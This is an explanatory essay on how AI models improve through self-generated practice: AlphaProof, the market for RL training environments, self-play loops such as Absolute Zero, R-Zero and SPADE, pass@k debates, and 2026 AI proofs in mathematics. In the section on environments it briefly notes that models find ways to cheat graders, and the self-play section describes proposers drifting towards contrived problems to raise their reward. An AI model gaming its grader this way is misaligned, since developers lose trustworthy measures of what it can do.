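AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton use as their main example, applies AlphaZero's algorithm to proofs in Lean. A position is what remains to be proved, a move is the next step of the proof, and a win is a complete proof that Lean accepts. Lean checks each step, so the program can abandon a failing attempt early, whereas R1-Zero's answers were checked only at the end.

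AlphaProof started with roughly 100,000 human proofs, far too few for this kind of practice. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes training the company's Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Because a problem can have several translations, this produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to disprove each statement as well as prove it, so even a translation error that made a statement false could provide practice. Working through these statements generated the roughly hundred million proofs that Silver and Sutton cite.

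DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which people had translated into Lean. AlphaProof continued to train during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, proved those it could, and learned from these proofs until it could prove the original. For a claim about all whole numbers, a variation might cover only the even ones.

AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the programs solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days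 on the others.

Training on variations shows how computation can make up for missing experience. Nobody had written a graded set of exercises for that Olympiad problem, so AlphaProof generated its own, and a proof checker could verify its solutions without human help. DeepMind's researchers published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025 and acknowledged that it still could not solve other kinds of difficult problem.

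### What people still supply

Both systems began with human knowledge. DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, and DeepMind credits the many volunteers who built Lean and its library of formal mathematics with making the program possible.

People also wrote most of the problems. DeepSeek's reasoning set included 26,000 maths questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of which a program had generated. R1's readable examples took further human work. People first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and later checked a model's rewrites in the same style. RLVR does remove the need for people to write out solutions, so a model can make many attempts at one problem, each of which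 would otherwise have taken an expert's time.

For tasks beyond maths, people also build the training environment, which consists of the actions a model can take and whatever responds to them. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with hundreds of tasks such as making a table of revenue by region. Each task needs an instruction and a grader that decides whether the model has carried it out. Specialised start-ups build many of these environments, as do AI developers and older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing. Mercor bought one of the start-ups, Deeptune, in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

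A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. A few hundred would cost several million dollars, though developers can reuse them for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a faithful copy of a complex product, such as the messaging program Slack, at around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, though rare ones cost $20,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much.

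The main difficulty is keeping quality high. One researcher complained of many useless environments that were buggy copies of websites, hastily written with AI. A grader usually needs many revisions before models stop finding ways to cheat it. Companies can find experts easily enough, but struggle to manage them and to make sure the experts aren't having a language model do the work.

Spending on this human labour is growing fast. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, and 91% of it came from developers of AI models. About two-thirds of revenue goes to the company's contractors, who include lawyers, doctors and researchers. 茄子 (2026) reports these figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, citing a financial document obtained by The Information. The figures cover more than RL environments. Forethought also warns that such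 revenues considerably overstate how much top-level expertise goes into the leading models, because they include profit margins and less skilled work.

Figures for China are even less certain. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) estimates the country's core budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan (roughly $150 to $300 million). But the six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data companies alone (EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, 2026). The second figure covers more kinds of data, which may explain the difference. Neither figure lists spending on environments separately.

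Computation still costs more than environments. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, while one projection put OpenAI's 2026 spending on computation for research and development at about $19 billion. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computation to train on each task, which is more than most tasks cost to make.

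## Can a model keep setting itself useful new problems?

Language models practise mostly on problems that people wrote, which eventually become too easy for them. AlphaProof addressed this for one Olympiad by generating variations of each contest problem to practise on. Since 2025, researchers have tried to generalise this approach so that a model writes its own problems and makes them harder as it improves.

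In most of these methods, a proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and both learn by RL. The solver is rewarded for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, and is zero for problems the solver always or never gets right, since those provide no training signal for GRPO.

### Two early loops

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both propose and solve tasks built from small Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the proposer might write a program that doubles a number and adds 1, and give it the input 5. Python runs the program and gets 11. The solver may have to predict the 11, find an input that produces 11, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running code checks the answer, so nobody has to know it in advance.

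The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is 0 if all or none of them succeed. A task that the solver gets right once in ten attempts earns 0.9, and one it gets right nine times earns 0.1.

The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, but the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder (7 billion weights), had already been pretrained on human text and code. Its average score on maths and coding tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which is 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every practice task was a program. Some models that had practised on human-written maths problems scored higher in maths, up to 45.8, so the lead in the average comes from being good at both subjects.

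Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, did without the code as well. One copy of a model writes maths questions in words and another copy answers each of them ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If s is now the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer earns

1 − 2|s − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn the full reward of 1, and nine earn 0.2. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agree. Three rounds of this raised the maths average of a 4-billion-weight model by 6.49 points, from 42.6 to 49.1.

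Huang and colleagues also trained their models with Absolute Zero. The 4-billion-weight model then scored 46.4. An 8-billion-weight model rose from 48.6 to 52.7, compared with 53.7 under R-Zero. R-Zero has some advantage on maths tests because it practises on maths questions.

A good part of these gains doesn't depend on training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the final average fell by just 1.4 points. In R-Zero, the 8-billion-weight model made about two-thirds of its gain with an untrained proposer, though the smaller model made only a third. Much of the benefit seems to come from practising on problems the model could already write without that training.

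### Wrong answers that win the vote

R-Zero's scores stop rising quickly. Huang and colleagues measured the maths average every 15 training steps, which is one round of the loop:

| Training steps | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 15 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| 30 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| 45 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 |
| 60 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 |

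Most of the improvement comes in the first round. After that, the scores level off and then fall. The fall starts later for the larger model than for the smallest.

Majority voting is one likely reason. In the earlier question about how many numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 6 or 8, suppose six of the ten attempts count the overlap twice and answer 28. Then 28 is treated as correct, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. The problem gets worse as the proposer improves, because the proposer is rewarded for questions on which the answers split, and the majority is least reliable on those questions. According to VentureBeat, the share of R-Zero's majority answers that were right, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Huang told the outlet that this is a fundamental problem for the approach.

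A proposer can avoid the vote by solving the problem before setting it. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), by Liu, Belli and colleagues, the proposer explores AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps such as a to-do list and a payment service. It carries out a job, saves the resulting state of the apps, and then describes the job in words. The solver gets the description and has to reach the same state, which is known to be reachable because the proposer reached it. The proposer also saves states along the way, so a solver that completes two of four steps gets a reward of 0.5 instead of nothing.

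| Training of a 30-billion-weight model | AppWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| R-Zero's method, with a vote on the final state | 47.3% |
| Explorer-Zero | 59.7% |
| RL on tasks written by people | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then RL on tasks written by people | 69.2% |

This is close to the result with human tasks, which took AppWorld's makers months to prepare. But reliable checking explains only part of the gain. Without the intermediate steps, Explorer-Zero completed 45.8% of tasks, slightly fewer than the version that relied on voting. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation, those two versions tied. The gain depended on the intermediate steps because they give partial credit and lead the proposer to build longer tasks out of connected parts.

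### Hard problems that teach nothing

A problem may not be worth solving even if its answer can be checked correctly. A proposer whose reward depends only on the solver's success rate can raise that reward by making its problems messier, much as a teacher could make long division harder by adding digits.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the model that proposed problems to prove in Lean drifted over a long run towards statements with many alternatives joined by "or". These made up over 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the problems it started from, and the conclusions of its statements grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could solve more of the proposer's problems than before, but it made less progress on the problems the researchers cared about.

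The remedy begins with a fixed set of 3,323 target problems, from school to undergraduate level. For each target still unsolved, the proposer writes a simpler, related problem. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and cleanly stated the new problem is. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score. For example, a hard but contrived problem might earn 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while a slightly easier but cleaner one earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

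Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate where it would level off. They estimated that the full method would eventually solve 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. Since the fitted ceilings can shift by about 1.1%, the Guide's own contribution is barely detectable. The full method's estimated ceiling was 7% above that of ordinary RL. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to matter more than the Guide, because a proposer that saw neither targets nor Guide scores did no better than ordinary RL.

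The 7-billion-weight model eventually solved more of the targets than a related 671-billion-weight model that had four tries at each. The small model had practised on those same problems for 200 rounds and made 6.3 million attempts in total, so the result shows what repeated practice can achieve on a fixed list of problems, but not that the small model is better at mathematics in general.

People also influenced how the Guide judged problems. The researchers read the problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and adjusted the Guide's instructions. They expect that harder targets will need a Guide that also learns, because what counts as a helpful stepping stone will change.

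In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network, with links between neighbouring ones. If the network is well connected, a proposer that moves through it at random is enough, in theory, to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. Most of those theorems could still be pointless, and Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity to counter the drift towards contrived statements.

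### Shrinking variety

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a proposer writes whole practice environments, each a Python program with its own rules, available actions and scoring. The proposer first reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 maths and science documents. By a standard measure of diversity, 68 in every 100 of its environments were effectively different. In a stripped-down version where the proposer saw no outside text, the figure was about 4 in every 100, and late in the experiment the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

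SPADE also has a cleverer test of difficulty. The proposer writes a hint for each environment, and the solver plays both with and without it. The reward is based on

average score with the hint − average score without it

A task earns nothing if it is impossible, because the solver scores 0 with or without the hint, or if the solver has already mastered it. In one published example, the hint raised the solver's average from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. The final reward combines this difference with a larger bonus for environments that the solver wins about half the time.

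The researchers tested a 30-billion-weight model on eight sets of maths, science, coding and reasoning problems that it had not practised on:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without human documents | 53.5 |
| Without a memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| 400 environments built by people | 53.0 |
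| Untrained proposer without the memory | 40.5 |

The partial versions peaked early and then got worse, while the full version did best late in the 400-step run. The full version's scores rose by 14 to 18 points on three of the four sets of logic and reasoning puzzles, the tests most like SPADE's own games, but by only about a point on AIME, the American maths contest. Even at the end of training, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments.

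The solver can lose variety too. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with a popular relative of GRPO, its attempts at each problem became nearly identical. It then solved each problem either every time or never, so the proposer earned no reward and stopped learning. They prevented this by switching to an update that uses only problems solved at most half the time.

### Starting from random weights

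All of these loops begin with a model already trained on a lot of human text, so "zero data" describes only the practice stage. Cowsik and colleagues instead started two small networks from random weights. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict the output one byte at a time (a byte is a number from 0 to 255). The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts the researchers added. It can express any computation, and every string of instructions runs without an error. One early program prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on.

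Since a reward for difficulty alone can lead to random bytes, the researchers wanted output that the learner can't yet predict but could learn to, and they measure this with

r = |g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the learner's error on the program's output would change with each weight. θ_now is the current weights, and θ_past is the weights from halfway back through training. P rescales each weight's change using values the training algorithm already stores, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The reward is large when learning this output would push the weights along the same line they have been following.

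If the learner has mastered a pattern, g is close to zero and so is the reward. Random bytes produce a large g, but it points in no consistent direction and mostly cancels out. For a piano pupil, a rewarding piece would build on the scales she has practised this year, unlike a nursery rhyme or a page of random notes.

Cowsik and colleagues tested how much the generator's learning matters by also training a learner on programs drawn at random from the same language, and it improved far more slowly. None of 164 million random programs printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The self-play generator had found all four within 512 rounds, or about half a million new programs. The researchers also trained fresh learners on output from different stages of the generator's training. Later output had higher epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Finzi and colleagues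 introduced, and learners trained on it predicted real data better.

The main test used text, images, audio and other data that the learner had never trained on. Its error fell along a power law as computation increased:

L = E + K/F^b

L is the error in bits per byte, F is the computation in FLOP, E is a floor that more computation can't lower, and K and b are constants fitted for each kind of data. A larger b means faster improvement.

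| Data | b for self-play | b reported for training on real data | Fall in error above the floor for ten times the computation, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 25% |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 28% |
| Audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 | 45% |
| C program code | 0.116 | 0.17 | 23% |

These rates are similar to those for training on real data, even though the network has seen none. But its error levels off at a higher value, so it can improve as fast and still end up much worse. In a test with a million weights, its error on web text was 5.34 bits per byte. Drawing programs at random gave 7.75, and guessing all 256 values with equal probability would give 8. But a simple table of how often each character occurs in English would do better than 5.34.

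Self-play also reduced the amount of real data a model needed to finish training. A model that started with the self-play weights needed 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million from random weights, and 421 million tokens of images, compared with 588 million. By the end of training, the two models' errors were much closer together. The comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play, which the researchers treat as work done once and shared among many later models.

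All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, over a hundred times fewer than R-Zero's 4-billion-weight model. The researchers never trained them on real text or DNA, but they did use the networks' error on both to choose settings such as the learning rate.

### What computation can't supply

The missing table of letter frequencies illustrates a distinction that Cowsik and colleagues draw between two things a model learns from data. Universal structure means patterns found in many kinds of data, such as repetition, counting and brackets inside brackets. Contingent information means facts that happen to be true of one world or dataset, such as the French word for "dog" or the melting point of iron. A computer can generate universal structure by running programs. It could also print every possible melting point for iron, but no amount of computation would show which one is right.

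They express this by extending a standard formula for how a language model's error depends on its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

- L is the model's prediction error, and E is the part that no model could remove.
- N is the number of weights, so A/N^α is the error that comes from the model being too small.
- D_c is the effective amount of contingent information in the training data, and B/D_c^β is the error from not knowing enough facts.
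- D_u is the effective amount of universal structure, and C/D_u^γ is the error from not having learned enough general patterns.
- A, B and C set the size of each kind of error, and α, β and γ set how fast it shrinks.

Self-play increases only D_u. Suppose that E is 0.5 bits per byte and that the other three terms start at 0.3, 2 and 1, for a total of 3.8. If γ is 0.25 and self-play multiplies D_u by 10,000, the last term falls from 1 to 0.1 and the total to 2.9. With a model of the same size, further self-play can never bring it below 2.8, because the 2 bits due to missing facts stay where they are. (A model can still pick up some facts from the text in front of it, which is how a learner that has never seen English can adapt to it a little.)

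The formula is an interpretation that fits the results, and the experiments don't measure D_c and D_u separately. It also predicts the observed power law only under the assumption that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate. Still, the distinction explains much about the other loops. SPADE's documents and AppWorld's apps bring in information that the model could not have worked out by itself, and SPADE did much worse without its documents.

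### Is the experience unlimited and targeted?

Several of these methods generate targeted experience in the sense that their problems are at the right difficulty at least part of the time. Targeting useful problems is harder. Absolute Zero targets only difficulty, and the self-guided method gets its direction from a list of theorems that people chose.

A model can generate unlimited problems for itself, but nobody has shown that it can generate unlimited useful ones. R-Zero peaked within three rounds. Even the self-guided method is projected to level off at solving about two-thirds of its target problems, although the fitted curve assumes a ceiling exists, and errors in translating the problems into Lean may have made some of them impossible. Every method discussed here also needs some way to check answers. *G-Zero* (2026) and *J-Zero* (2026) attempt self-play on open-ended tasks, and J-Zero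 uses a learned judge.

Larger models seem to benefit more from self-play, which is the best reason to expect further gains. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a coding model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 to one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion, and SPADE's gains also grew with size. The largest model in any of these experiments had 30 billion weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's R1. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that a proposer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express, so a stronger model should at least keep producing useful new problems for longer. A much longer run with a much larger model, scored on problems outside the training loop, would show whether it ever stops producing them.

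## Does this training take AI beyond what it learned from people?

A model could practise on well-chosen problems for months and only become more reliable at things it could already do. To go further, it would have to solve problems that its pretrained version couldn't, outperform the best people at a task, or discover something that nobody knew.

These claims need different evidence. To show that practice took a model past its pretrained version, researchers have to give both versions the same problems and the same number of attempts. To show that it is better than the best people, they have to show that it can beat them in a match or solve a problem they tried and failed to solve. To show that it has made a discovery, they have to check that the result is correct and new. In 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, found a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study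 prime numbers. Anthropic reports that Claude had subagents (other instances of the model) look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and download 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work.

Even when a model makes a genuine discovery, practice may have contributed little to it. The model also learned from human text, it may have used a lot of computation on that one problem, and a mathematician may have guided it.

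### Can the pretrained model already do it?

Researchers usually compare a trained model with its pretrained version, the base model, by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice p is unknown. Researchers generate n attempts at a problem, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

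pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

which they then average over all the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k for a large k measures whether a model can reach the answer at all, even if only rarely. This matters for RL because, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) explains, RL can only reinforce a correct solution if the model sometimes produces one.

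Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a test consists of two problems, A and B:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 before training | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Pass@1 after training | 90% | 0.05% | 45% |
| Pass@256 before training | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Pass@256 after training | 100% | 12% | 56% |

Accuracy almost triples, but the model nearly loses the ability to solve B. At a 2% success rate, there is an 85% chance that all eight attempts at B fail, in which case GRPO learns nothing from B. Updates from problems like A keep pushing the model towards whatever works on A.

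Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, across several model families and RL algorithms, on tests of maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. The base models were already reasonably likely to produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. They concluded that a trained model's reasoning ability comes from its base model and cannot exceed it. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did add new ways of reasoning.

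Some of the base models' success at large k could be luck. Answers on AIME, the American maths contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Luck is a poor explanation for the coding results, though, because a random program practically never passes its tests.

It is also unclear how much we can conclude from finding a solution within the base model's range, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. Before training, AlphaGo Zero's random network also gave some chance to every legal move, but it would be odd to say that it already knew how to play Go. Saying that a solution is within the model's range is only meaningful for a realistic number of attempts, k, so the choice of k matters a lot.

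### Why the results disagree

One reply is that Yue and colleagues' models had not trained for long enough. The 2025 ProRL paper argued that longer RL training extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model, according to the review in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026). But longer training can also make a model worse if it practises the wrong problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan et al., 2026) tracked individual problems through training, not just the average score. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. It could no longer solve others that the base model had solved, and these losses offset a growing share of the gains as training continued, so the average can fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

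They then sorted problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded, and trained a separate model on each group. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests. Training on problems with more successes could lower it, and the decline tended to grow with the success rate. A model that practises only on problems it already solves well gets better at those but may become less able to solve others. The problems that extend the range of what a model can solve are also inefficient to train on, because nearly every attempt at them fails.

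*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar view from theory. On easy problems, concentrating probability on the approach that works helps. On problems at the edge of a model's ability, a small sample of attempts can commit the model to a wrong approach, so training should preserve variety. The paper proposes using the base model's estimated success on each problem to decide how training should treat that problem. It still agrees with Yue and colleagues about ordinary RLVR, which it says can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains.

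The full title of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* makes a stronger claim, that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. This tradeoff isn't mathematically necessary. On any single problem, pass@k rises whenever pass@1 does, so overall pass@k can fall only if the model succeeds less often on other problems. Whether that happens depends on the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which puts practice problems in a deliberate order, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

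Problems with many steps suggest a different answer to Yue and colleagues. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. If mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.02%. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 12% of the time. Mistakes often aren't independent, so real figures would differ, but becoming more reliable at steps it already knows can still let a model solve long problems that were practically out of reach.

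So the base model tends to catch up with the trained model when training concentrates on problems the base model can already solve, the trained model's attempts become alike, and the test uses fairly short problems and is scored by the average. The trained model can stay ahead when it practices on problems the base model almost never solves, when its attempts stay varied, or when the test requires long chains of reasoning. I think this evidence supports the claim that RLVR can take a model past its pretrained version, but a higher accuracy score doesn't show that it has.

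How much pass@256 matters also depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form wants one right answer and can't pick it out of 256 attempts, but a mathematician with a proof checker can run all 256 and keep one that passes.

### Beyond the best people

Board games are the clearest evidence that self-generated experience can produce better-than-human skill. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and DeepMind published its method, so little besides self-play and search could explain its strength. Such skill can still have gaps. For example, the Go program KataGo has had trouble with rings of stones.

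There is now a great deal of evidence from mathematics. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December 2026, dozens of open problems had been solved within a few months, some by AI alone and others by people with a lot of help from AI.

These results meet the test for new knowledge because nobody had the proofs before. It is much harder to tell how much self-generated experience contributed to them.

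### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

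The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted. Several independently written proof checkers then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks that also confirmed the generalized hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

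Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a collaboration in which Alpöge, who had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, guided the work to the right analogous situation for the real problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge. The mathematician Stepanov had earlier settled a related problem using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages.

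In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The announcement does show that a person chose the direction, but it doesn't show what Claude would have done without that guidance. It also shows how much the proof draws on existing mathematics, including Stepanov's argument and methods from across number theory. People may also have been getting close to a proof without AI. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without it.

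### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Human guidance played a much smaller part in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps, a 31-digit number when n is 100. Faster methods were known, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

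In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which describes a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such c exists. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process, roughly as much text as a hundred long books. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result also has a formal version in Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time.

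The discovery has no practical use yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. It becomes faster only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the puzzle's conditions). The discovery's importance is theoretical, since many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis.

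### What the developers disclosed

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased internal model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results on 6 October 2026, a success rate of about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 (21%) are counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying many cases. Each result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens.

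Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results. This left people little chance to guide the agent as it worked, although they could still help by choosing the problems and writing the prompts. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. The tokens for an earlier group of ten results, from August, cost only about $2,000 in total. People then used the same model to turn those arguments into manuscripts, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

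These disclosures describe human guidance fairly well and, to some extent, the computation used to solve the problems, but they leave out how training produced the skill. Anthropic's statement on 3-SAT, for example, gives the date, the number of tokens and the human role, but describes the model only as an internal research model. A checker's acceptance of the proofs is not evidence that they came from practice on checkable problems, because Lean would accept the same proof from a model that had learned only from textbooks.

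Practice probably contributed a great deal. RL alone made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at contest maths, and the leading developers have very likely used far more of it since. A direct test would give the pretrained version of one of these models the same open problems, the same number of tokens and the same proof checker. If it solved almost none of the problems, training after pretraining would deserve most of the credit. DeepMind's account of AlphaProof comes closer to such a test because it describes the training in full, but AlphaProof solved contest problems that people had already solved.

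### Does the skill carry over to other tasks?

Most work has no proof checker, so it matters whether practice on checkable tasks also improves a model at other tasks. It clearly does when the tasks are closely related. In Absolute Zero (2025), practice on small programs raised a coding model's maths score by 15 points. But programming and maths have a lot in common, since both require keeping track of exact quantities over many steps.

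The benefit seems to shrink as tasks become less like those the model trained on. SPADE's model (2026) gained at least 14 points on most of the puzzles that resembled its training tasks, but only about one point on AIME math problems.

R1-Zero became strong at contest maths but stayed far behind R1 on everyday requests. Some of that gap may come from R1-Zero's awkward writing and switching between languages, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how far reasoning skill carries over from maths to everyday requests.

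Very general patterns can carry over to more distant kinds of data. Cowsik and colleagues (2026) found that small networks first trained through self-play on computer programs later needed about a third less real audio and image data.

Forethought thinks generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited, so it expects that automating AI research may require practice data for most parts of the job. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle how widely RL generalises. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

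Forethought also distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network that has mastered chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm produced networks that mastered each game, using a separate run of tens of millions of self-play games for each. An algorithm can therefore be very general while the skills it produces remain narrow, and the resources needed for each new skill depend on how much practice the algorithm requires.

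## How does self-taught AI compare with a human learner in experience and in computation?

AlphaZero played tens of millions of practice games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. Programs that teach themselves generally need many more games or hours of practice than people do to learn the same skill. Some of them may still need no more arithmetic operations than a person does, depending on how much computation a brain performs.

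### Games and hours

Assuming a professional Go player has studied for 15,000 to 30,000 hours, or about 7 to 14 years of full-time work, they could have played 15,000 to 30,000 one-hour games if they did nothing but play. Real players play fewer because they spend much of their time on exercises and other people's games.

After 36 hours of its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimates that this took about 2.5 million games, which would take nearly 300 years of nonstop play at an hour each. AlphaGo Zero therefore needed roughly 80 to 170 times as many games to reach the top level as the human professional in our comparison.

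Part of this gap comes from teaching. Silver and colleagues point out that people have built up Go knowledge from millions of games over thousands of years, which professionals learn from. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover this knowledge itself, and it doesn't look slow compared with everyone who has ever played Go. Three hours into training, it was greedily capturing stones like a beginner. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although this capturing sequence is among the first things people learn.

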